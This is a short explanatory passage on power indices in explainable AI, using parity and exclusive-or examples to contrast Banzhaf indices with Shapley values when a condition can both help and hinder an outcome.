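A condition can also help bring about an outcome in some contexts and help prevent it in others, which cannot happen in a simple game. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explainable AI, gives an example with three conditions in which these effects cancel and every condition has a Banzhaf index of 0. This happens, for instance, if the outcome occurs when an odd number of the three conditions are present. The Shapley value of each condition is then 1/3, since the outcome occurs when all three are present and efficiency requires the values to sum to 1. But efficiency does not always prevent values of 0. If there are two conditions and the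 outcome occurs when exactly one is present, both have a Shapley value of 0, although the outcome depends entirely on them.
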